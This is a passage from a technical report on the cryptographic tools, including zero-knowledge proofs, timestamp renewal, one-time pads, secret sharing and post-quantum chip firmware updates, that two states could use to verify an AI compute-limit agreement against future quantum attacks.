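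B also has to know that the values come from a polynomial of limited degree, since A could otherwise make up a table that passes every check. A test called FRI checks this by repeatedly halving the number of terms in the polynomial. For example, 3x³ + 5x² + 2x + 7 can be split by even and odd powers into (5x² + 7) + x(3x² + 2). If we write y for x², the expressions in brackets become 5y + 7 and 3y + 2. B picks a random number, say 2, and A adds twice the second expression to the first, which gives 11y + 11. After about 30 such steps, a polynomial with a billion terms shrinks to a single number. B checks at random positions that A carried out each step correctly.

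These openings make the proof larger. If each random position has a one-in-two chance of exposing a false proof, B needs 128 positions to reduce A's chance of success to 2^−128. In a table of a billion values, each position comes with 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, so the openings take about 123 kilobytes. The smaller tables from the halving steps add more. Practical designs reduce the total somewhat, but a STARK is still often a thousand times as large as a Groth16 proof.

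Proof size matters on a blockchain because users pay to store every byte. Even so, networks built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum already use STARKs, according to IPTF's *PQ Threat Landscape*. A few hundred kilobytes would be negligible for two states that send each other terabytes of training records, so A and B have little reason to accept the risks of Groth16.

### Replacing B's questions with a hash

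In a STARK, B sends random challenges while A builds the proof. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 that A can generate each challenge itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far. A cannot predict the hash before it fixes its commitments, so the challenge works as well as a random one. A can then produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

The Fiat–Shamir step gives A a new way to cheat, because A can change its commitments slightly and hash again until it gets a lucky challenge. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−128, an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 attempts. Grover's algorithm cuts this to about 2^64 rounds, but designers can restore the security margin by opening more positions.

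Cryptographers took a long time to rule out better quantum attacks. The usual security argument runs a cheating prover up to the challenge, rewinds it, and runs it again with a different challenge. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum cheater cannot simply be rewound. Replacement arguments use the quantum random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a table of random values that an attacker can look up in superposition. *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2019) shows that, in this model, proofs with three messages stay sound after the Fiat–Shamir step. Cryptographers also proved a similar result in 2019 for short hash-based proofs with more rounds, according to *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024).

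These theorems cover idealised designs. Ivezic notes that someone still has to show, for each system in use, that its shortcuts satisfy the theorems' conditions. Ordinary mistakes have caused more trouble so far. In March 2026 the security company OtterSec reported that six proof systems left a value out of the hash, so a prover could choose that value after seeing the challenge. Most of the fixes took one or two lines of code.

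If B is available while A builds the proof, B can send its own random challenges, so the proof doesn't need the Fiat–Shamir step. But then only B would have good reason to believe the result, because an outside body could suspect that A and B had agreed on the challenges in advance.

### Lattice-based proofs

Lattice-based proofs could avoid elliptic curves and be smaller than STARKs. A commits to a list of small numbers by publishing the results of equations the numbers satisfy, and it could cheat only by finding a different list of small numbers that gives the same results. Like Pedersen commitments, these commitments can be added together, but only while the numbers stay small. Ivezic reports that recent designs need tens of kilobytes to prove the value of a polynomial with about a billion terms.

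Most lattice-based proof systems use structured lattices to save space, so Anthropic's quantum algorithm is relevant to them too. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* also points out that many such systems have been proven secure only against ordinary computers, even though the problems they rely on may be hard for quantum computers. For an agreement signed in 2027, hash-based proofs are the safer choice.

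### What proofs about neural networks cost

Proving that a model produced a certain output is much easier than proving how it was trained. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 zkGPT proved a pass through the much smaller GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The times cover the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately. In their design, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot train the model to pass that particular test. The developer then proves what score the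 committed model gets on those texts.

This would suit an agreement that limits what models can do. It would be less useful for a compute limit, because a score is weak evidence of how many operations a run used.

Proofs of training itself have covered only small models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would suit B well. The developer commits to the data and weights, proves that training on those data produced those weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about either without revealing the data or weights. However, such proofs are slow to generate. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with ten million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. The proof is 1.63 megabytes regardless of the number of steps.

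One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 512 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.3 × 10^13 operations, so proving it in 131 seconds means proving about 10^11 operations per second. That is about 1/4,000 of the rate at which a chip in the compute-limit example performs operations without proving them. At that proving rate, a million machines would need about 31 years to prove a frontier run of 10^26 operations. This estimate is optimistic, because training involves steps that these proofs leave out. At Kaizen's pace, the same million machines would need very roughly 200,000 years.

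A could instead prove a random sample of its work. If a proving machine costs about as much as a chip, proving one operation in 100,000 at the faster pace would add about 4% to the cost of the run. B would have to choose the sample after A had committed to the whole record. Like re-running, this could miss a small violation, but A would not have to load its weights into a shared data centre. Nobody has yet demonstrated this method on a large model.

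### Google's proof about its own attack

Babbush and colleagues withheld their attack circuits and instead published a proof that the circuits stay within stated limits on qubits and gates. The proof is a good test case because, like A, they wanted to convince sceptical outsiders of a claim about a secret file.

They first published a SHA-256 hash of each circuit, which commits them to it. They then wrote a program that simulates a circuit for adding two points on the curve, the main step of the attack, and checks the results on 9,024 inputs. The program derives these inputs from the circuit, using the Fiat–Shamir idea, so nobody could pick easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have less than a 2^−130 chance of passing every test. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong results, so the circuits don't have to be perfect.

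Google ran this program in SP1, a system that can prove that almost any program ran correctly. SP1 divides the run into pieces of about four million instructions, makes a STARK for each, and combines them into one. But SP1's STARKs do not yet hide the secret input, so Google wrapped the final one in a Groth16 proof, which does.

A quantum computer could therefore forge the published proof, even though most of the work behind it uses hashes. Babbush and colleagues call this "a practical irony" and note that the proof is sound for now because no such computer exists. Once one does, a newly published proof of this kind would prove nothing, but the old one would still count if people could establish that it appeared earlier. The circuits would stay secret even then, and Google could still reveal them and show that they match the hashes.

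The first forgery came within weeks and needed no quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes bugs the security company found in Google's program that let a circuit perform its most resource-intensive operations uncounted. The company used them to produce a valid proof for a circuit that appeared to use none of these operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The cryptography had worked, but it proved only that a faulty program had accepted the circuit. If A's proofs rely on a program that adds up operations in a training record, B's experts need to examine that program as closely as the mathematics.

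### What a later break does to each tool

*Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a broader kind of signature, because the main danger to both is forgery. The table applies this distinction between secrecy and forgery to the tools in the compute-limit example. "Reversing" a hash here means finding an input that produces it.

| Tool | What the attacker learns to do | Exposes old secrets? | Permits new forgeries? |
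|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Solve the underlying problem | Yes | No |
| Digital signature | Solve the underlying problem | No | Yes |
| Pedersen commitment | Calculate discrete logarithms | No | Yes, including false openings of old commitments |
| Hash commitment | Make collisions | No | Yes, but only with new commitments |
| Hash commitment | Reverse the hash | Possibly, if the random number is short | Yes, including false openings of old commitments |
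| Groth16, Bulletproofs, Halo 2 | Calculate discrete logarithms | No | Yes |
| STARK with zero knowledge | Make collisions | No | Yes |
| STARK with zero knowledge | Reverse the hash | Possibly | Yes |
| Lattice-based proof | Solve the lattice problem | Depends on the design | Yes |

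## Keeping secrets and records safe for decades

A later break in the cryptography would expose recorded traffic and let forgers sign reports with old dates. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a public guide from October 2026, calls these threats "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and "Trust Now, Forge Later". A and B can still protect an old report years after the chip signed it if they act before the algorithm fails, but they can't protect data that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

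### What an eavesdropper could record

Verification creates traffic that would not otherwise exist. In the compute-limit example, the agreement leads A to send its weights to a trusted data centre abroad, perhaps over cables that B or a third state can tap. Storing a terabyte costs tens of dollars, so an eavesdropper can keep everything and decide later what to decrypt. The eavesdropper may not need to wait for quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are storing data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature.

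The periods in this table are rough assumptions.

| Data | What it could reveal | Years it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Usage reports from civilian chips | How busy a company's clusters are | 2 |
| Usage reports from military chips | When a weapons programme began and how large it was | 25 |
| Evaluation results | A model's scores, and any dangerous instructions it produced | 2 for scores, decades for instructions |
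| Weights sent for re-running | The model itself | 3 |
| Inspectors' messages | Suspicions, negotiating positions and names of informants | 25 to 50 |

US rules allow the government to keep the identities of confidential human sources secret for more than 50 years, so the inspectors' messages may need the longest protection. Those messages are also the smallest item on the list, which makes them easier to protect.

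An eavesdropper normally has to break each key exchange separately. At 18 minutes per key, Google's hypothetical quantum computer could break about 29,000 keys a year. If each of a million chips opened its own connection to B every day, the eavesdropper could read only one connection in 12,500. But A would probably send a model's weights over a single connection, so the eavesdropper would need to break only one key to expose the most valuable data.

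### Mosca's inequality for two kinds of data

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets should change their algorithms sooner than others. By his inequality, some secrets come out too early if the time they must stay secret plus the time needed to change algorithms is greater than the time until quantum computers can break the current ones.

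Suppose the agreement starts in 2027 with elliptic curve key exchange. A US executive order from June 2026 sets a 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to post-quantum key exchange (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). If A and B keep to the same date, the changeover time Y is 3 years. Germany's cybersecurity agency reasonably expects a code-breaking quantum computer by about 2040 (Alcazar, *When will quantum computing break cryptography?*, 2026), so we can set Z, the time until a break, to 13 years.

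| | Weights | Military usage reports |
|---|---|---|
| X, years the secret must last | 3 | 25 |
| Y, years the changeover takes | 3 | 3 |
| X + Y | 6 | 28 |
| Z, years until the break | 13 | 13 |
| Years the last data sent would be exposed | 0 | 15 |

The weights have seven years to spare. If the break came in 2032 instead, Z would be 5, and weights sent in 2030 would become readable a year before they stopped needing to be secret.

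The military reports fail the test even if A and B change over instantly, because they must stay secret for 25 years and the assumed break is only 13 years away. For a break in 2040 to expose no report that must still be secret, A would have had to stop using elliptic curves in 2015, the year Mosca's paper appeared. These reports need stronger protection from the first message.

The calculation also assumes that the replacement stays secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's urgency surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are "all relatively new". Nobody knows the Z for ML-KEM itself, which is a good reason to combine it with Classic McEliece for 25-year secrets and to consider methods that need no hardness assumption.

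### Why an old signature needs a date

Suppose that in 2040, B accuses A of carrying out a forbidden run in 2028. If anyone can forge P-384 signatures by 2040, B's old usage reports will need a date that an international body can trust.

Companies face the same problem with audit records for AI systems. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, describes the records that Codebat Technologies makes for medical and pharmaceutical AI. Each record contains eight hashes followed by a signature. The hashes cover the model, code, input, output and hardware state, among other things. Firms may have to keep these records for 10 to 30 years. The current signatures use Curve25519, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects is already weak.

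A timestamp solves the problem for as long as it can be trusted. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) showed how to extend that period by putting a new timestamp on the old one before the old method fails. The internet standard *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) uses this idea for data that people must keep for 30 years or more.

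### Renewal step by step

For the usage reports in the example, renewal might go like this:

1. In 2027 a chip signs a report with P-384, and B checks it. B puts that hour's reports into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and signs both. B stores the report, the hashes that link it to the root, and the certificates needed to check the signatures.
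2. In 2031, while the authority's first signature algorithm is still secure, B hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one with an ML-DSA signature. B doesn't have to open the reports for this.
3. In 2036 cryptographers begin to doubt the hash function. B hashes every report again with a new function, together with all its earlier timestamps, and has the new root timestamped.
4. In 2040 the international body starts with the newest timestamp, which is still secure. It proves that the 2031 timestamp existed in 2036. That one proves that the first timestamp existed in 2031, when nobody could forge it. The first timestamp proves that the signed report existed in 2027.

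The third step has to cover the reports as well as the timestamps, because a timestamp contains only a hash of the report. If the hash function fails badly enough, a forger may find a different report with the same hash, and the renewed timestamp would be equally valid for it. Haber and Stornetta's original proposal renewed only the timestamp, and Bayer and colleagues corrected the mistake a year later.

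Re-hashing requires B to read every stored signature. If a million chips each sign once a minute with ML-DSA-65, B holds about 17 petabytes of signatures after ten years, and just reading them at 10 gigabytes a second would take 20 days. B would probably have enough warning to finish, because hash functions have tended to fail slowly. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical method for finding SHA-1 collisions, but nobody produced one until 2017.

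Signing takes little computation by comparison. Kao suggests protecting old records in batches of 4,096, with one post-quantum signature on the root of each batch's hash tree. A million chips produce about 526 billion reports a year, or 128 million batches. At Kao's rate of 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second, one processor core would sign them all in about seven hours. A single tree could also cover the whole year, with 39 hashes linking each report to the root.

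Renewal weakens the evidence slightly over time. *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) found that the security of a hash-based scheme falls with the cube of time. If that means a forger's chances grow with the cube of time, keeping an archive for 30 years instead of three multiplies them by up to 1,000, a loss of about 10 bits of security. A and B can make up for this with a longer hash.

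### When a renewal comes too late

Suppose instead that B puts off the first renewal until 2035, and A secretly breaks P-384 in 2034. A can now write a report dated 2028 that makes one of its chips look idle, sign it with that chip's key, and add a forged timestamp with the same date. If A gets this report into the archive before the renewal, the new timestamp will cover the forgery along with the genuine records.

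Every signature in the chain would pass its check, but the chain would break Gondrom and colleagues' rule that each timestamp must be valid when the next one is made. Nobody can apply this rule correctly without knowing when the algorithm failed. If people learn in 2038 that A had the method in 2034, all the reports that depended on a P-384 timestamp in 2034 lose their value as proof, including the genuine ones from 2027. Renewing them again would only prove that they existed in 2035.

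To limit the damage, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate sets of timestamps that use different hash functions, authorities and signature algorithms. If B's second authority had used SLH-DSA from the start, A would have had to break SLH-DSA as well.

A late renewal would also raise a legal problem. In *Q-Day and the international legal order*, Truby and Baysal (2026) warn that forged records could undermine trust in digital evidence. They find that international law covers the risks from quantum computers only partially and indirectly. A and B should therefore specify in the agreement which archives count as evidence and who decides when an algorithm has failed.

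### Hash chains that several parties hold

An archive can timestamp reports without signatures. Each day, it hashes the previous day's value together with the Merkle root of the new reports and gives the result to several parties. To backdate a report to 2028, a forger in 2040 would have to change the value for that day and every later one, and the new values wouldn't match the copies the other parties hold. The scheme depends only on the hash function, so it would still work if every public-key algorithm were broken.

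The company Surety has run a hash chain for timestamping documents since 1995 and prints its current value in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). Libraries in many places keep copies of the newspaper, so nobody can quietly change an old value. When researchers found attacks on the hash functions Surety had used, it switched to using two newer ones in parallel and offered to renew its customers' old timestamps.

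The more often the parties receive a value, the less a dishonest archive can shift a date. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* finds that with weekly publication, the archive could misdate a document by a few days, but never by more than a week. A and B could exchange values daily and also deposit them with the UN and a few neutral states. Thirty years of daily 32-byte values take up 350 kilobytes, which would fit in a printed book.

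A deposited hash proves that a report is no newer than the deposit. To prove that it is no older than its stated date, the report should contain a random number that B chose on that date, which the chip could not have had earlier.

A may worry that the archive will leak its secrets. In *ELSA* (2018), a design for long-term storage, the service that renews the timestamps receives only unconditionally hiding commitments, which reveal nothing about the data. A quantum computer could open Pedersen commitments to false values, but *Proof in a Bottle* (2026) shows that a dated record made while the discrete logarithm problem is still hard can keep them binding afterwards.

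### One-time pads

A one-time pad can protect secrecy unconditionally, whereas timestamps don't protect it at all. Encrypting a terabyte of weights takes a terabyte of key, which is 8 trillion random bits. A generator that makes a gigabit a second would produce them in about two and a quarter hours. The pad fits on one small drive, and a courier can carry the second copy to the trusted data centre. Both sides must destroy the key after use, because anyone who steals it later can read the recorded traffic.

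Users of a one-time pad must also never use it twice. Combining two messages encrypted with the same pad cancels out the key and leaves a mixture of the two texts. In the 1940s, Soviet code makers issued duplicate pages of their pads, and American codebreakers used the mistake to read some of the Soviet Union's secret messages.

A courier who can carry a terabyte of one-time pad to the data centre could carry the weights instead. The pad is worth the trouble only if A has to send data at short notice, or if it fears that someone will copy the drive on the way, since A can replace a pad that may have been copied but not a set of weights.

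Inspectors' messages are a better use for a one-time pad. If a team sends one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of key lasts almost three years, and the inspectors can bring a new drive when they rotate. A pad doesn't stop someone from altering a message, so the inspectors would also need authentication tags made with secret keys. These tags can be unconditionally secure too, and they use only a little more key.

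### Splitting a secret among custodians

A might have to keep its training records for decades in case of a dispute, but might not trust anyone to hold them. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret among custodians so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97. Party A picks a random number, say 15, and gives the custodians the values of 42 + 15x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. Any two of these points determine the line, which gives 42 at x = 0. One custodian has only one point, and every possible secret has a line through that point, so the custodian can't narrow down the secret alone.

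The protection now depends on people rather than on mathematics that somebody might break. Under the two-of-three rule, B can read A's secret if it controls two custodians. A might prefer five custodians, with three needed to open the record. Each share is as large as the secret, so a one-terabyte record would then take up five terabytes.

A patient thief could steal one share in 2028 and another in 2035. Designs such as *PROPYLA* (2017) therefore have the custodians renew their shares regularly. In the example, they could add the values of 20x to their shares, which leaves the secret unchanged because 20x is 0 at x = 0. The new shares are 77, 15 and 50. A thief who combines the first custodian's old share, 57, with the second's new one, 15, gets 2 instead of the secret, 42.

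The shares also have to reach the custodians. If A sends them over connections protected by elliptic curves, an eavesdropper can record them all and rebuild the secret once that encryption is broken. Delivering the shares by courier avoids this. *MULTISS* (2025), a French design, instead uses quantum key distribution between the custodians, along with timestamps to prove that the data hasn't changed.

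### Not sending the data

A could carry its weights to the trusted data centre on drives, so that nobody could record them crossing a network, and watch the inspectors destroy the drives after the re-run. Only the hashes and a pass-or-fail result would leave the building. A could also have its chips report less, for example by sending a daily total instead of one for every minute, but B would then find it harder to spot unusual patterns.

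Physical delivery is slower than using a network, and it exposes A to theft by people with access to the building. But B checks only a sample of A's jobs, so the number of deliveries would be manageable. For weights, it is probably better than any form of encryption. Usage reports from a million chips and urgent messages from inspectors still need a network.

### Quantum key distribution

In the original version of quantum key distribution, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes each random bit in a single photon, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon with one of the same two settings, also chosen at random. They then announce their settings and keep only the bits where their settings matched, which become their shared key.

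An eavesdropper has to measure each photon without knowing the setting. Half the guesses will be wrong, and a wrong guess gives the receiver a random bit, so intercepting every photon puts errors into a quarter of the bits the sender and receiver keep. On a perfect line, comparing 100 of the kept bits would miss such an eavesdropper less than once in a trillion times. Real lines also introduce errors, which makes eavesdropping harder to detect.

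The best argument for this method is that it leaves an eavesdropper nothing useful to record. A and B must authenticate their announcements, or an impostor could pose as each of them to the other. If they use a post-quantum signature for this, it only has to stay secure during the exchange, so someone who breaks it in 2040 still cannot recover a key from 2027. China uses the technique to protect military and government communications, according to Truby and Baysal.

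The rate at which quantum key distribution generates keys limits how much data a one-time pad can protect. At one megabit a second, which good systems reach over some tens of kilometres, generating a pad for one terabyte would take 93 days. Operators usually use the keys with AES instead, so the data is only as safe as AES.

The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution for US national security systems. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* gives five objections:

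- It does not authenticate the sender, so users still need public-key cryptography or keys delivered in advance.
- It needs special equipment and dedicated links, which are hard to upgrade or patch.
- Long routes often need trusted relays, which add costs and give insiders a chance to steal keys.
- Its real security depends on the engineering and is hard to validate. Researchers have broken several commercial systems.
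- An attacker can block the link simply by disturbing it.

French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies reached a similar view in a joint paper in 2024.

The first objection matters less to A and B than to most users, since diplomats can deliver a short authentication key by hand. The relays are a much bigger problem, because a fibre link between two distant capitals would need many of them, and each would briefly hold the keys. A satellite could replace the relays, but A and B may have to trust it in the same way, and one of the two states might own it. Blocking is also worse in arms control than in banking, because A could cut the link and blame a fault.

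A short link avoids the relays. B could run a fibre from its embassy in A's capital to an inspection site tens of kilometres away, and use the keys as one-time pads for its inspectors' messages. At one megabit a second, the link would produce more than ten gigabytes of key a day, about ten times what the team in the earlier example needs. B would still have to compare the link's price with that of sending a drive by diplomatic courier every three years.

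## Replacing algorithms in chips already installed

Renewed timestamps keep old reports useful as evidence, but if P-384 fails, B also needs a way to authenticate the reports that A's chips sign afterward. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in a working system. AI chips have less of it than web browsers because some of their cryptography is fixed in the silicon.

### Which parts of a chip can change

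| Part | Purpose | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code in read-only memory | Checks the signature on the first firmware that runs | No |
| Fused hash of the maker's public key | Identifies the key that the boot code accepts | Only if the maker left spare fuses |
| Fused identity key | Signs certificates for the chip's attestation keys | No |
| Signature circuits | Calculate one kind of signature quickly | No |
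| Firmware | Counts usage and writes reports | Yes |
| Software on the server | Exchanges keys and encrypts data | Yes |

Boot code is a pattern in the silicon, identical in every chip from the same production run. A fuse starts as a 0, and burning it makes it a 1 permanently. Some makers use fuses to cancel leaked keys. They burn the hash of a list of keys into fuses. If a key leaks, they burn another fuse to cancel it and sign later firmware with the next key on the list. But if every key on the list uses P-384, the spare keys don't protect against an attack on P-384 itself.

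Key exchange is the easiest part to replace because it runs in ordinary software. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Department of War is looking for encryption software that would let it move to post-quantum methods by the end of 2029 without changing hardware.

New firmware can also add a post-quantum signature to a chip's reports, if the security processor has enough memory. Signing with ML-DSA usually takes tens of kilobytes of memory, though slower versions need less than ten. In December 2026 the NSA advised operators to make sure their systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

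### When the boot code accepts only an old signature

Suppose the boot code in A's chips accepts any firmware with a valid P-384 signature from the maker, and A learns to forge that signature. Even if the maker has already sent out firmware that signs reports with ML-DSA, A can replace it with firmware that uses the same key to sign false totals. A can then send B false reports without breaking ML-DSA.

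Stern (2026), in slides for a National Cryptologic Foundation conference, advises that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature for the root of trust. For chips that lack one, the maker can add a second layer of signatures. The boot code still checks the first piece of firmware with P-384, but that piece then checks everything after it with a hash-based signature. This stops a hacker who can alter only the later firmware, but not A, which can rewrite the first piece and leave out the check.

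The extra layer is much more useful in chips that derive their keys from their code, a design called DICE. Each chip has a random secret in its fuses that only permanent hardware can read. Whenever the chip starts, this hardware hashes the secret together with the first piece of firmware and passes only the result to the firmware, which turns it into an ML-DSA key pair. B registers the public key. If A loads a forged first piece, the hash and therefore the key will be different, and B will receive reports signed with a key it doesn't recognise. This protection depends on the hash function and on nobody reading the secret out of the fuses, but not on P-384. Since any change to the first piece also changes the key, the maker should keep that piece short and avoid updating it.

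B's inspectors can also register new keys in person. They write the approved firmware into the server's memory, restart the chip, and record its new public key over a direct cable. This can work even after P-384 fails, if the inspectors know they are connected to the real chip and that it is running the firmware they installed. With eight chips per server, a million chips fill 125,000 servers. If each team handles 50 servers a day, 25 teams would need 100 working days. But in chips without derived keys, A could load forged firmware as soon as the inspectors left.

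Another option is to isolate chips that nobody can update. A large training run needs fast links between chips, so A could keep its old chips in small groups with only slow connections between them, and B could monitor those connections. The chips could still run finished models for customers. B could also assume that a few old chips work full time on a forbidden run. Such a run takes about 8,000 chips, so 2,000 chips that B can't verify would use up a quarter of B's margin.

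The last resort is to replace the chips, as owners of smaller devices already have to do. Petersson (2026) explains in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that nobody can update the firmware of a YubiKey, a small device for secure logins. When a flaw in its security chip became public in 2024, owners who wanted a hardware fix had to replace the device. They will have to replace it again to get built-in post-quantum algorithms.

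### Updating before the old algorithm fails

A chip accepts an update because the maker has signed it with the old algorithm. Once others can forge that signature, the chip can't distinguish the maker's update from a forgery, so the maker's update has to arrive before then. It also has to remove the old algorithm because, as Hurst points out, a device with a new root key remains exposed for as long as it also accepts the old one.

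If the boot code can check both kinds of signature, A, B and the maker could change the algorithm in four steps:

1. The maker issues firmware, still signed with the old algorithm, that adds the new one.
2. Each chip generates a new key pair and signs the new public key with its old identity key. B registers the new key with a timestamp.
3. The chips sign every report with both algorithms for a trial period, so that B can find any that fail.
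4. The maker issues firmware, signed with the new algorithm, that makes the chip reject the old one. Each chip then burns a fuse to block earlier versions.

Without that fuse, A could reinstall the earlier firmware, which still has a valid signature. Security engineers call this a rollback. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose can raise its minimum firmware version 32 times. Burning a fuse too early is risky because the chip can't go back to the old firmware if the new version is faulty. The fuses also don't stop someone who can forge the maker's signature, because that person can give false firmware any version number.

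If both sides still support the old algorithm, an attacker can also force them back to it without reinstalling anything. In 2015 researchers showed that someone able to alter traffic could make many browsers and websites fall back to 512-bit RSA keys, which were weak enough to break. Support for these keys was left over from US export rules of the 1990s.

State A could try something similar by claiming that a fault prevents some chips from producing ML-DSA signatures and offering reports signed only with P-384. B should refuse such reports from any chip that has completed its trial period. B is better placed than a YubiKey owner, who, as Petersson notes, generally can't make a website use a stronger algorithm.

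### Why firmware gets hash-based signatures

Since nobody can replace the boot code, the signature it checks should depend on as few assumptions as possible. Hash-based signatures rely only on the hash function that the boot code already uses to measure the firmware. A two-kilobyte signature also adds almost nothing to the size of firmware that is several megabytes long.

At one release a week, an LMS tree with 1,024 keys would last almost 20 years. The signing counter is less of a risk here than in A's chips, because the maker holds it. But the maker can't copy the private key out of its signing hardware, and would lose the key if that hardware broke. It can prepare for this by fusing a hash of several LMS keys and storing the private keys in different places.

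The NSA approved LMS and XMSS for signing firmware in 2022, two years before NIST finished standardizing ML-DSA. Tested products using LMS and XMSS were already available. If the NSA had waited, chips sold in the meantime might have kept an elliptic curve signature check in their boot code for their whole working lives.

### The timetable

Most of the dates that A and B could adopt come from US bodies. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the deadline for all such systems, old and new. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) requires government agencies to remove as much quantum risk as is feasible by the end of 2030.

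Under its 2024 draft timetable, NIST would discourage only keys at the 112-bit security level, such as RSA-2048, after 2030. So P-384, which NVIDIA uses, would remain acceptable until 2035. According to Hurst, British authorities have kept to the timetable they published in 2025.

Companies moved faster than governments after the NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating their own systems in several years' time, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop accepting P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites.

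The certificate authority Let's Encrypt is speeding up its work on post-quantum certificates. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gives a tentative target of early February 2027. Cloudflare has moved its target for full migration forward by two years, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

| Date | Who | What changes | Did the date move in December 2026? |
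|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant | No |
| Early February 2027 | Let's Encrypt | Post-quantum certificates become available | Work accelerated |
| 15 March 2027 | Google | Chrome rejects P-256 keys of certificate authorities | New date |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies finish migrating their own systems | Yes, from several years later |
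| 2027 | Cloudflare | The company finishes its migration | Yes, from 2029 |
| 31 December 2030 | US agencies | Agencies have removed as much quantum risk as feasible | No, but a June order had moved it from 2035 |
| After 2030 | NIST's 2024 proposal | NIST discourages keys at the 112-bit level | No |
| 1 January 2031 | UK | Organisations finish their most important migration work | No |
| After 2035 | NIST's 2024 proposal | NIST forbids RSA and elliptic curve signatures | No |

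In February, Google (2026) was already planning to introduce post-quantum certificates in Chrome in the first quarter of 2027. In September, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reported similar plans at Cloudflare. Google's bigger change in December was to set a date for rejecting an old algorithm, with only 102 days' notice.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 affected keys, which belong to eight of the 43 certificate authorities in Chrome's program. About 23% of current website certificates depend on them. Authorities that already have keys on a larger curve can switch to those, but Google's authority has none. Even so, most website operators won't notice the change, because nearly all the affected certificates expire before the deadline.

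An AI chip's identity key has to last as long as the chip, so A and B can't rely on routine renewals. They could give every chip a second, post-quantum key at registration and use that key for real reports one week a year. This follows Hurst's advice to build ways of changing algorithms and practise using them in working systems.

Many organisations have yet to start replacing their certificates. The head of the security company Artemis told gHale that 95% of the certificates it sees across its customers still use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.

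### How many chips are involved

In October 2025 NVIDIA said it had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. It expected to ship 20 million processors from the next two generations by the end of 2026. Each newer chip contains two processors, so the total is about 14 million chips, not counting those that Google and others make. Most will probably stay in service until 2031 or 2032, if they last the usual five or six years.

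NVIDIA expected about $500 billion in sales from those two generations, or roughly $50,000 per chip, including networking equipment. At that price, replacing the million chips in the compute-limit example would cost $50 billion. If the chips were halfway through their working lives, A would lose about $25 billion in remaining value. Sending 25 teams of inspectors for 100 days would cost a tiny fraction of that.

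A could also wait until its old chips are retired. Suppose it replaces a sixth of its million chips every year, and all the chips it buys from the start of 2030 support post-quantum signatures, as Intel promises for its new platforms. At the start of 2033, the year for which IBM plans its Blue Jay quantum computer, half of A's chips would still be old. The last old chips would be retired at the end of 2035, and until 18 days before then A would still have the 8,000 it needs for a forbidden run. B would therefore still be at risk when 99% of the chips had been replaced, because 10,000 old ones would remain.

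The last few systems often take the longest. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect the internet's address book. US agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but almost 17 years later NIST can still find federal domains without it.

### Who controls the updates

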